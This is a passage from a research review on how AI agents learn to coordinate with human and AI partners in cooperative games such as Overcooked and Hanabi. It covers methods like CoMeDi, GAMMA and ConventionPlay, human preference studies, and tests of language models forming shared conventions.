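Sarkar and colleagues showed this in a small game in which two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a heavy penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of games between the two conventions. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and the new convention earned a perfect score when paired with a copy of itself. With β = 1, the two conventions scored perfectly together in 24% of games, so they were no longer very different.

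For Overcooked, the researchers generated eight conventions and trained one agent to imitate all of them while also maximising its self-play score. The 25 participants played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. The table shows the average number of dishes served.

| Agent | Cramped Room: with people | Cramped Room: with own copy | Coordination Ring: with people | Coordination Ring: with own copy |
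|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 5.52 | 3.68 | 5.36 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 4.68 | 2.48 | 3.06 |
| Partners rewarded for acting differently | 3.36 | 2.75 | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 4.36 | 2.08 | 3.47 |

CoMeDi clearly beat the other agents in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring it also outscored an expert human, who averaged 3.25 when playing with a separate group of eight people (p = 0.045). The study did not test fictitious co-play or a clone-trained agent with human partners.

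Part of this success may simply reflect greater skill at the game. When paired with its own copy in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi served over 50% more dishes than the self-play agent did with its copy. Mixed-play also gives agents practice in positions that an incompatible partner helped to create, much like Gessler and colleagues' training from varied starting points. A test with equally skilled agents would show more clearly how much the different conventions contributed.

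### Drawing new partners from a model

A pool of eight or even 96 partners is still a small sample of the ways people might play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a model that can produce a new partner for every game. Their method, GAMMA, uses two networks. An encoder reads a recorded game and summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, written z. A decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts that player's next action. The two networks learn together by maximising

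expected Σ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) − β · KL(q(z | recorded game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first part rewards accurate predictions of each action aₜ. The KL penalty keeps q, the encoder's summaries, close to a standard bell curve, N(0, I). A designer can therefore draw z from that curve and expect the decoder to act like a plausible player, even one whose style falls between those in the recordings. The cooperating agent trains by reinforcement learning, with a new partner drawn for each game.

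The recordings can come from programs, people or both. In one version, Liang and colleagues trained the model on recordings of programs, then adjusted it with a small amount of human data and drew styles from near the average of the human games.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in Multi-strategy Counter, a new kitchen with both onion and tomato soups. The "maximum-entropy population" in the table resembles fictitious co-play but also rewards its partners for varied behaviour.

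| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA trained on fictitious co-play partners | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA trained on CoMeDi partners | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA trained on that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA trained on human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
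| GAMMA trained on the maximum-entropy population and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

GAMMA usually improved on the partners it learned from, and the version that combined programs with human games came first in both kitchens. However, GAMMA's lead over the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit could easily be chance (p = 0.64), as could the combined version's lead over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter (p = 0.43). The model trained only on human games did worse than an ordinary clone in Multi-strategy Counter.

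The clone-trained agent scored about twice as high as fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. Likely reasons include that Liang and colleagues' fictitious co-play population came from eight training runs instead of 32, and that they had about three times as many human games for Counter Circuit. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the number of training runs and the amount of human data, and neither study shows that human data is unnecessary in general.

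CoMeDi's poor result in Multi-strategy Counter shows a weakness of mixed-play. None of CoMeDi's partners ever made tomato soup. If one cook follows an onion plan and the other a tomato plan, they can ruin a pot beyond recovery, and mixed-play penalises conventions that cannot recover from such mixtures. GAMMA could not make up for this when it learned from the same partners, because the recordings contained no tomato soup.

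Random draws may also produce too few of the partners an agent most needs to practise with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) search GAMMA's range of styles for partners the agent does badly with, then train it with them. They keep the partner model fixed during the search, since an unrestricted adversary could learn to sabotage the game. In their test with 40 people, the resulting agent did better than agents trained with earlier methods. Kang and colleagues' state blocking instead varies the game, closing off some states during training so that partners have to find other ways to do the task.

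### Recognising a convention during play

A varied pool gives an agent experience of many conventions, but the agent must still work out which one its current partner is using. CoMeDi's final agent has no memory, so it can respond only to what it sees in the kitchen at that moment. It may go clockwise with someone for half the round, then turn the other way when both directions look equally good. One participant complained that the agent sometimes broke the flow the two had established.

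Memory is enough for an agent to follow its partner's convention when that convention is obvious. In Sriraman and colleagues' matching game, two players simultaneously choose one of eight options in each of 20 rounds. When all the options were worth the same, a fictitious co-play agent earned 95% of the possible points with partners who never changed their option. Each failed match loses 5% of the points, so the agent usually needed only about one round to find its partner's option.

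The training pool also affects which conventions an agent learns to recognise. Self-play finds some conventions much more often than others, so a random sample of self-play partners may include very few that follow the rarer ones. Sriraman and colleagues grouped partners by how well they scored with each other, then drew equally from each group. This raised scores by up to 40% in a version of the matching game with some hard-to-find conventions. The method assumes that new partners are equally likely to follow any of the conventions. That is reasonable when nothing is known about them, but it would be wrong for drivers in a particular country.

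A partner's convention is much harder to recognize in Hanabi, where it may show only in how they respond to a rare combination of hint and hand. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei et al., 2023) paired agents built for zero-shot coordination with partners trained by other methods. The agents did badly at first and needed millions more steps of play to adapt. In most cases, off-belief agents adapted no faster than agents trained by a simple method in which each player learns independently. Being a safe partner at first meeting is evidently a different ability from learning a new partner's habits. All the partners were programs, and no person could play millions of moves while an agent adapted.

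An agent could adapt faster if it didn't have to relearn the game along with the partner's convention. Shih and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, compare it to a basketball player who joins a new team, already knows how to dribble and shoot, and only has to learn the team's signals. Their agent has one network module for the task, shared across partners, and a separate module for each partner. When it meets a new partner, it keeps the task module and trains only a new partner module. It can also reuse a partner's module on a new task, as two teammates might keep using a raised hand to ask for a pass.

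This division works best when skill and convention are easy to separate. A cook needs to know how to fill a pot whichever way the partner walks. But in Hanabi, judging whether a card is safe to play requires interpreting the partner's hints, so a task module trained with one set of partners may contain some of their conventions.

### Holding out for a better convention

So far the agent has only followed, but people adapt too, as Carroll and colleagues saw in Cramped Room. Some of Strouse and colleagues' participants described adapting to their partners. One found it most efficient when the agent chose a role and kept to it, so that the participant could take the other. Another said that some partners were too chaotic to adapt to. An agent may therefore do better by keeping to a good convention until the person adopts it, if it behaves consistently enough for the person to recognise the convention.

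In the game that gives 10 for matching on A and 8 for matching on B, holding out for A is worthwhile if the person is sure to switch soon enough, but an agent usually doesn't know whether they will. Suppose the person starts with B, and the agent thinks that with probability p they will switch permanently to A after two mismatches, and that otherwise they will never switch. The agent can choose B from the start, or try A for three rounds and then copy the person's latest choice.

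Over 20 rounds, choosing B earns 160. If the person switches, trying A first earns 10 × 18 = 180, a gain of 20. If they don't, it earns 8 × 17 = 136, a loss of 24. The attempt pays on average when 20p > 24(1 − p), or p > 0.55. Over 100 rounds, the possible gain grows to 180 while the possible loss stays at 24, so the attempt pays once p exceeds 0.12. More generally, if the person would need k mismatches before switching and the game lasts T rounds, the agent should try A when

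p > 4(k + 1) / (T − k + 4).

A poor starting convention makes the attempt worthwhile even in a short game. If B yields 4 instead of 8, the threshold for 20 rounds falls from 0.55 to 0.11.

The agent also has to decide when to give up. Suppose 40% of people switch after one mismatch, 10% switch after three, and the rest never switch. The table compares three plans by average total score, again with B worth 8.

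| Plan | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose B from the start | 160 | 800 |
| Try A for two rounds, then copy the person | 162.4 | 866.4 |
| Try A for four rounds, then copy the person | 157 | 877 |

In a short game, the agent should make one brief attempt to get its partner to switch, and give up before the slower people would have switched. In a long game, winning over another 10% of partners is worth two more lost rounds with those who never switch. These figures leave out any lasting harm from a failed attempt. Trying would be less worthwhile if the person lost patience, or started choosing at random because the agent seemed unpredictable.

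### ConventionPlay: testing whether a partner can change

Frozen partners give an agent no practice in making such an attempt. ConventionPlay, which Sriraman and colleagues introduced in October 2026, adds partners who can adapt to some conventions but not others. It works in three steps:

1. Train agents in self-play and group them into conventions according to how well they score with one another.
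2. Train a set of followers, each as a best response to partners from a limited selection of conventions.
3. Train the final agent with both the self-play agents and the followers.

At first, the final agent cannot tell a partner who will never change from one who could switch to a better convention. It learns to try a more valuable convention and see whether the partner joins in. If the partner doesn't, the agent follows the partner's convention. Nobody programs this behaviour directly. The agent learns it because it earns the highest average score with the mixed group.

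Sriraman and colleagues tested the agents in the matching game, a game about meeting at one of six landmarks, and a simulated manufacturing task. The table shows the agents' score with each partner, as a percentage of the best possible score with that partner, when every convention had a different value. "Trained followers" are new partners built by the procedure in step 2. The hand-written followers use fixed rules, such as sticking with one option until the agent chooses another that the follower knows.

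| Test partner and agent | Matching | Landmarks | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners: fictitious co-play | 95 | 87 | 53 |
| Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | 86 | 97 | 63 |
| Trained followers: fictitious co-play | 39 | 75 | 18 |
| Trained followers: ConventionPlay | 81 | 91 | 67 |
| Hand-written followers: fictitious co-play | 49 | 63 | 28 |
| Hand-written followers: ConventionPlay | 51 | 78 | 68 |

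In the matching game, trying to lead slowed coordination with a fixed partner that used the least valuable convention. ConventionPlay took three to six rounds to settle on that convention, while most other agents took one to three. The delay lost it few points because the convention was worth little, but those points were a large share of what it could have earned with that partner.

ConventionPlay's advantage with followers was often large, partly because two followers can get stuck. In the manufacturing task, each may wait for the other to commit to a way of building the object, and an agent that goes first ends the wait. But in the matching game, ConventionPlay's advantage nearly disappeared with the hand-written followers. Leading is less useful when the agent doesn't know which better conventions the partner could adopt, and many of these followers knew only one alternative to their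 usual option, which the agent had to find among seven possibilities.

The partners in all these tests were programs. People may notice what an agent is trying to do sooner than programs would, or may be trying to lead at the same time. If both give way in the same round, they swap options and mismatch again. How long people keep to a convention before switching is the main unknown in the calculation, and a designer would have to measure it for the specific task.

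### Breaking a convention so that the partner understands

An agent can also depart from a convention for a single move without trying to replace it. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) studies actions that would ordinarily make no sense. A partner who trusts the agent to be sensible concludes that the circumstances must be unusual and works out what the agent knows. For example, when a driver stops on an open road for no visible reason, the driver behind suspects an obstacle ahead.

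In a Hanabi finesse, Ada gives a hint about Cy's red 2. The hint would be a blunder unless Ben held the red 1, so Ben concludes that he has it.

Hu, Sokota and colleagues designed an algorithm that looks for such moves. For actions that the ordinary policy would avoid, it checks whether a partner who noticed the action could identify a response that makes it worthwhile. It was the first method to produce finesses in simulated Hanabi games.

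Whether to attempt such a move depends on how likely the partner is to understand it. Suppose an ordinary hint gains 1 point, while a deviation gains 2 if the partner understands and loses 1 otherwise. If the partner understands with probability q, the deviation gains an average of 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 points, so it beats the ordinary hint only when q is above two thirds. An agent that often breaks conventions for no reason lowers q, because its partner learns to treat odd moves as mistakes. A partner who never knew the convention has no reason to find the move odd and will misread it.

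## Which partners people prefer

A person who can't understand an agent's moves may stop trusting it, or want another partner, even if the team scores well. Many experiments with Hanabi and Overcooked record only the score. Those that also include surveys show that people's opinions of their partners don't always match the team's score.

### Predictable, legible, trusted and preferred

An agent is predictable if its partner can tell in advance what it will do, as when a player always discards their oldest card. It is legible if the partner can tell from a move what the agent is trying to achieve. A finesse is legible to people who know the move, even when it surprises them. Ben may not expect Ada to point to Cy's red 2, but he can see why she did.

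A person trusts an agent if they believe it will help them reach their goal when they are uncertain and could lose something by relying on it. Preference is a choice between partners, and it can depend on trust, predictability and the score. None of these guarantees another. For example, a predictable agent can still play badly, and an agent that cooks quickly can earn the team a high score while its human partner has no idea what it is doing.

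### SmartBot and the other-play agent

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's opinions of a partner follow the score. Twenty-nine adults played with two programs. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules, which in such programs often come from human knowledge of the game. It averaged 23.0 points when paired with a copy of itself, making it the strongest rule-based program of its time. The other learned through other-play with the auxiliary task, like the bot that Hu and colleagues tested with people.

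Each participant played a practice game, then three games with one program and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and did not reveal which program was which. After each game, participants rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" from 1 to 7. At the end they compared the two programs directly.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but this doesn't prove that the programs were equally good partners. The same analysis estimated an improvement of 5.3 points from the first three games to the last three, with a standard error of about 2, so it could probably have missed a difference of two or three points between the programs.

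Participants clearly preferred SmartBot to the other-play agent. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable and the better player, though their scores offered little evidence of this. Mental workload was the only direct comparison without a clear winner. Some participants reported a low workload with the other-play agent because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

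Four participants who did very well with the other-play agent still preferred SmartBot, three of them as strongly as the scale allowed. Over three games they scored 57, 68, 70 and 68 points with the other-play agent, compared with 28, 48, 35 and 54 with SmartBot. Across all participants, ratings of how well the team was playing rose only slightly with the score (r = 0.28), and ratings of the agent's own play were not significantly related to the score.

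Opinions also depended on experience. Siu and colleagues classified participants as experts if they rated their own Hanabi experience 6 or 7 out of 7, which gave 19 experts and ten novices. Novices rated the two programs about the same. Experts rated the other-play agent much lower than novices did on teamwork, understanding and being understood, and how comfortable they felt playing with it. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly.

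The researchers suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that this fails when a partner's moves fit no familiar pattern. They cite as support that experience correlated with higher scores for SmartBot (r = 0.25) but not significantly for the other-play agent (r = 0.19). Those correlations are too similar to show that experts could use their knowledge with only one of the agents.

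Clashing conventions would explain the experts' dislike well. Hu and colleagues had already noticed that their other-play agent used colour hints in ways that experienced players usually don't, and novices have fewer expectations for an agent to violate. But the two programs differ in much more than their conventions, and the survey measured most of these opinions with a single statement each. It measured predictability by whether people considered the agent a reliable teammate. Having people guess the agent's next move would have been a more direct test.

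### Wasted cards and low ratings

The same group followed this with a much larger experiment, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). They looked for properties of an agent that would predict whether people liked it and that designers could measure without human participants. They first assessed several Hanabi agents with measures of task performance and measures from information theory and game theory. Then 241 people played eight games each, four with each of two agents. The analysis used the last three games with each agent, and its main outcome was a teamwork rating, the sum of the answers to six survey questions.

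The score a person and an agent reached together only weakly predicted this rating. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. A designer would learn little from including the random agent, since people can be expected to score badly with it and dislike it.

Noise may partly explain the weak correlation between scores and ratings. People use rating scales differently, and a lucky deal raises the score without making the agent a better partner. Agents' average scores could therefore correlate more strongly with their average ratings than individual scores do with individual ratings.

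Ratings were much lower when the agent discarded a card it knew it could play. This move is nearly always what game theorists call dominated, meaning that some other move does at least as well in every case and better in some, because playing the card would have earned a point for certain. A rare exception is when the partner holds another copy and the team badly needs a hint token.

Such a mistake can annoy a partner more than it harms the team. If the agent discards a 1, for example, the team can usually play another copy, but the partner may have spent two tokens to identify that card. This could help explain why ratings correlate so weakly with the score.

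A person can also feel that an agent has wasted a hint when the agent has made no such mistake. Suppose Ada says "red" to mean "play this card", but the agent learns only that the card is red. It doesn't know that the card is playable and may have good reason to discard it. To Ada, the discard looks the same as if the agent had understood her and blundered. A count of dominated moves includes only the blunder, so it measures lack of skill better than it measures clashing conventions.

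### Easy to read or conventional

Participants in the 2025 experiment gave some of their highest ratings to off-belief agents, which learn by starting from literal play. They rated SmartBot and the other-play agent about equally, so the experiment did not reproduce the strong preference for SmartBot found in 2021.

The two experiments' results may differ because of who took part. Only 93 of the 241 participants in 2025 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more, whereas about two thirds of those in 2021 rated their experience at 6 or 7. The novices in 2021 also rated the two programs alike. The design may also have contributed, because everyone in 2021 compared the same two programs directly, which makes a difference between them easier to detect.

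SmartBot follows human conventions, but people did not rate it above the off-belief agents, which had learned without any human games. This is evidence against the idea that people most want an agent that follows human conventions. Literal hints are useful to anyone who knows the rules, even if they have learned no conventions. Being easy to understand may matter more than sharing a convention, at least to people who know few conventions.

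Skill could also explain the preference. The off-belief agents scored well with copies of themselves and also scored higher with the participants. People may have liked them because the games went well, or because the agents rarely made obvious mistakes. Siu and colleagues tested only a few agents, and many of their measures were correlated. Anything that set the off-belief agents apart, such as stronger play, clearer hints or fewer wasted cards, would therefore correlate with high ratings even if people didn't care about it.

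Only level 1 off-belief agents play literally. The higher levels have conventions and interpret colour hints much as people do, so they could match a casual player's expectations better than SmartBot does. SmartBot is an imperfect representative of human conventions because neither experiment measured how closely its rules agree with what its partners expected.

The ranking might change with experienced players. The hanab.live community relies on signals that off-belief agents rarely use. An agent that missed these signals would seem to waste its partner's hints, even if its own hints were clear.

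A better test would pair the same people with a level-1 off-belief agent, a higher-level one and a program that follows the H-Group conventions. It would also compare beginners with players from hanab.live. If beginners preferred the level-1 agent even when it scored lower, legibility would be the best explanation. If players from hanab.live preferred the H-Group program at equal scores, shared conventions would matter apart from their effect on the score.

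### Ratings of a person, a rule-based program and a learned one

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, compare people's ratings of programs with their ratings of a human partner, which neither of these experiments does. They developed two questionnaires and tried them on 94 students. Each student played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a program called Piers and two with one called Rainbow. Piers follows rules derived from human play, and Rainbow learned the game by playing with Piers.

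The perceived cooperativity questionnaire covers one partner's behaviour, for example whether it made its goal clear. The teaming perception questionnaire covers whether the two felt like a team and what each contributed. Both use a scale from 1 to 6, and the table shows average ratings.

| Rating | Human partner | Piers (rules) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
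| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Feeling like a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Participants rated Piers almost as highly as human partners. Its perceived cooperativity was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, and its overall teaming score did not differ significantly. On the question closest to predictability, human partners and Piers both averaged 3.7, while Rainbow averaged 2.3. Rainbow scored more than a standard deviation below Piers on both questionnaires.

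Before they filled in the questionnaires, participants learned whether they had played with a person or a program. This may have lowered the ratings of both programs relative to people, but it doesn't explain the large gap between the two programs.

Attig and colleagues predicted this order because they thought people would find rules based on human play easier to follow. But they also expected Rainbow to play badly, since agents that train with a single partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with other partners. They have not yet compared the ratings with the scores, so it is unclear whether the ratings reflect strange play or weak play. The participants may not have distinguished the two either, since those who found a partner cooperative also tended to find it competent, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.84 for the three partners.

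Training with a human-like partner may not be enough to make an agent easy for people to work with. Rainbow trained only with a program whose rules were derived from human play, yet people still rated Rainbow as hard to work with, perhaps because it had come to depend on that program's quirks.

Participants rated their own contribution about equally with all three partners. When playing with Rainbow, participants who thought it less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (r = −0.36). Attig and colleagues suggest that people may judge themselves favourably whatever happens, and that Hanabi gives them little choice about cooperating. When conventions clash, neither player is solely at fault, because each player's signals would have worked with a different partner, but these ratings suggest that people are likely to blame the agent.

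### Whether preference matters when scores are equal

People sometimes prefer the partner they score highest with. In the experiment reported in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three learned agents: GAMMA, Chaudhary and colleagues' extension of it, GOAT, and the paper's own agent. The paper's agent averaged 476 points, compared with 370 for GOAT and 356 for GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 ranked it first.

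A lead of more than 100 points is easy to notice, whereas participants in the 2021 Hanabi experiment had no clear difference in score to guide them. The winning agent's method also involves predicting its partner's intentions, so people may have liked how it played as well as its score. Strouse and colleagues' fictitious co-play agent also ranked first in both score and preference.

People's preferences between partners have practical consequences when they can refuse to play with one. If they have to play and the partners score the same, preference affects only how pleasant the game is. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 301 people each played one round of a coin-collecting game with one of four agents, rated how warm and how competent it seemed, and then chose whether to play another round with the same agent or alone.

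These ratings predicted the choice better than the person's score did (R² = 0.24 compared with 0.10, where 1 is perfect prediction). People were more likely to stay with an agent that seemed warm, but perceived competence made no significant difference. McKee and colleagues treat the choice as a stand-in for whether people would adopt an AI system.

The result may not carry over to Hanabi. In the coin game, a player who takes coins of the other player's colour leaves that player worse off, so how warm an agent seems partly reflects whether it took advantage of the person. Hanabi players cannot gain at each other's expense. In Attig and colleagues' Hanabi games, perceived cooperativity was more closely related to competence than to warmth for all three partners.

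The option to refuse can make a lower-scoring partner the better one to offer. Suppose people working alone on some task average 12 points. One agent raises this to 18, and 80% of people keep using it. Another raises it to 20, but only 50% keep using it. The averages over everyone, including those who go back to working alone, are

12 + 0.8 × 6 = 16.8 and 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 16.

The stronger agent does more good overall only if more than 60% of people keep using it. When two agents score equally and both improve on working alone, the one that more people keep using is the better choice.

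Someone who decides that hints are pointless may also stay in the game but stop trying to coordinate. This may hardly show in the score over three games, but it probably would over a long partnership. A designer could then notice the problem from low ratings before it shows in the scores.

People can also prefer a partner they score worse with. The four participants who did so well with the other-play agent scored between 14 and 35 points less over three games with the partner they liked better. Siu and colleagues nevertheless argue that experts' opinions matter for adoption, because experts are likely to be the first to use such systems in real work. In their 2021 experiment, they asked people which agent they preferred but did not let them choose a partner for another game, so it is unknown how many would have rejected the other-play agent.

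## Language models as partners

A Hanabi agent trained from scratch represents "red" only as a position in a list of numbers. Nothing in its training indicates that people have written guides to the game, or that a red arrow usually means "here". A language model learns from human text and may have picked up both facts. It can follow a convention described in words and use the meanings of words to guess what a partner will find obvious.

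Describing a convention to a model can help it coordinate. DeepSeek-R1 did better with the two-player human proxies when its prompt explained the H-Group conventions. With a stranger, however, the model has to infer whether they share a convention.

### Nine small games between models

Hayler and colleagues tested this judgement in games simple enough to show why a pair failed. They built text agents, which read the rules and the history of the game and choose one move at a time, and code agents, which write a program for both roles before the game starts and leave the play to it. In the prompts, they told the agents that their partner would be independent and asked for policies that would work with such partners.

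The nine games pose different problems:

- Cat & Dog offers a free but ambiguous signal and a costly clear one.
- Two ten-round versions of Cat & Dog let the players build a code by trial and error. In one of them, Alice presses buttons without seeing which signal each one sends.
- Two versions of Tiny Hanabi ask the first player to signal which of two cards they hold.
- A narrow tunnel and a fragile bridge require one player to go first.
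- Two matching games ask both players to pick the same lever or compatible cells of a table.

Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, and GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, played all nine games as text agents, each with another instance of itself. A game counted as a failure if the score was at or below a low threshold, such as 0 in Cat & Dog. Both models did well in the tunnel and the lever game. They failed between 4% and 53% of the time in the other seven. Hayler and colleagues argue that failures should be close to zero in games this simple.

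### Opposite codes, both called natural

In Cat & Dog, pairs made up of two different text agents averaged well below the guaranteed 5 that Alice can earn by showing Bob the animal. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "light on means cat" as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on means dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong.

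Some models had no code, so their signals carried no information. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and two others turned on the light no matter which animal they saw. A Bob who guesses after such a signal is right half the time, and the pair averages 0. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always showed the animal, and as Bob they quit when they saw only the light.

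Rewording the game without changing the payoffs also changed the models' choices. GPT models showed the animal more often when the signals were red and blue lights instead of on and off. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it went from showing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Having a copy as a partner should have made signalling safer, since the copy might share the model's idea of what is natural.

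Code agents had a similar problem. Their programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 when the same model wrote two programs separately, and −0.51 when different models wrote them. Many programs put the animals and the light settings in order and matched the first animal with the first setting. But some put "on" first, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which gives the opposite code. Alphabetical order would also fail between languages, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

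### Newer models and longer reasoning

More reasoning did not help two smaller models, though it might be expected to reveal that both codes are arbitrary. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, and Grok 4.1 Fast stayed near 0 throughout. With more reasoning, these models more often invented a convention and assumed that their partner shared it.

Three newer models did show the animal more often as their reasoning effort increased, but by very different amounts:

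| Share of choices that show the animal | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 overall, yet it chose the safe option far less often. The pattern was reversed for Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro relied on its private code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Alice, earned exactly 5 in every game of a later test, though that test had only five games with each of four partners. Neither general ability nor reasoning effort reliably predicts whether a model will account for the lack of a shared convention.

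Reasoning from a game's description has one clear advantage over learning by trial and error. In a game where one player's odd-looking move makes sense only if it reveals hidden information, two common training methods usually produce players that never make it. Several language models wrote programs that used the move correctly because they could consider changes to both players' strategies together.

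### How word meanings help and hurt

Meanings helped most in Hint-Guess. Each player holds cards with two features, and only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of their own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds a blue 1 and a red 2, and both players can see that the hinter holds a blue 1 and a green 3. If the target were the blue 1, the hinter would show their own blue 1. If the hinter shows the green 3 instead, the guesser can infer that the target is the red 2, even though those two cards share neither feature.

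Text agents from different models matched the published human average success rate of 75%. In a further test of four models, text agents gave the hint a person would be expected to give in every game that needed an exact match, a partial match or the kind of elimination just described. When a situation combined partial matching with elimination, they gave the expected hint 94% of the time and won 92% of games. Code agents had the same knowledge of words available but did poorly, because their programs sorted the cards or counted positions instead of comparing features.

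This is encouraging for play with people, but no person played with these agents. A hint that resembles its target also needs little prior agreement, because the resemblance suggests the answer. A hint without that resemblance, such as a light used to signal a cat, would need more.

Even an arbitrary rule can work if all the models pick the same one. In one version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player can signal card 1 with A and card 2 with C, or the reverse. Players score 10 if they use the same code and 0 if they don't, while a safe move scores 8, so signalling has a higher average score only if the chance of a match exceeds 80%. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them used A for card 1 and C for card 2. A method that ignores labels would have chosen the safe move and scored 8.

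The original Tiny Hanabi has different payoffs, and only the reverse code earns 10, so the payoffs favored a different code from the one the labels suggested. Some programs used the reverse code and others kept to alphabetical order. As a result, programs by different models averaged 6.48 together, although each averaged 9.48 when it played both roles.

Hayler and colleagues made that competition explicit in the semantic selection game. Two players must choose the same lever. One lever is worth the most, 1.01 points, but a big red arrow marks another. Gemini 3 Pro always chose the 1.01-point lever, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and the other models varied. Both levers are reasonable focal points, and the players fail to coordinate because they share no rule for choosing between them. People might have the same difficulty, but the experiment did not include them.

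### A shared text against arbitrary conventions

If developers can agree on a training method, they can also agree on a paragraph to put in every agent's prompt. Hayler and colleagues call such a paragraph a coordination-friendly definition. In their hand-written version, the agent is told to avoid any policy that assumes an arbitrary convention, and to check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use and whether the players could swap roles. This states the idea behind other-play in words, without requiring a list of symmetries.

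The table shows how often each text agent failed when playing with another instance of itself.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With the shared text | GPT-5.2 | With the shared text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round version | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Ten rounds, hidden button mapping | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
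| Fragile bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Table of cells | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. In the bridge game, Grok's pairs failed more often because each player waited for the other to go first. Their average score still rose from about −150 to −16, since waiting loses far fewer points than collapsing the bridge.

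In the later Cat & Dog test, all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 with the text. They averaged about 3.3 without it and 4.3 when the prompt instead included worked examples of good coordination from other games. The researchers consider the sample too small to show whether the examples helped.

The text's main drawback appears in the ten-round games. Showing the answer in every round earns 50 points. If Alice picks a code and keeps to it, Bob can guess in the first round and learn the code from the result. The pair earns 100 if the first guess is right and 80 if it is wrong, for an average of 90. Without the text, Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both scored exactly 50, because they never tried to form a convention. Hayler and colleagues prefer this mistake to relying on a convention that doesn't exist, and note that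 off-belief learning would lead to it too.

The text can also prevent agents from using a convention they already share. When code agents from different models played the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, the text lowered their average score from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8. Code agents clearly benefited from the text only in Cat & Dog and the semantic selection game.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise such texts, keeping those that improved scores in Cat & Dog and on the bridge. The winning text was about two thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations and to avoid those that depend on the partner inferring one unstated reason. Grok did better with this text than with the hand-written one, but neither text raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

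The hand-written test is too strict for play with people because it also rules out arbitrary conventions that they already follow, such as driving on the right. A better instruction would have the model judge whether its partner is likely to know the convention, but the models had difficulty with that judgement.

### Language models in Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of language models in Hanabi, reported in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with the same model in every seat and ten games for each team size, and used partial scoring.

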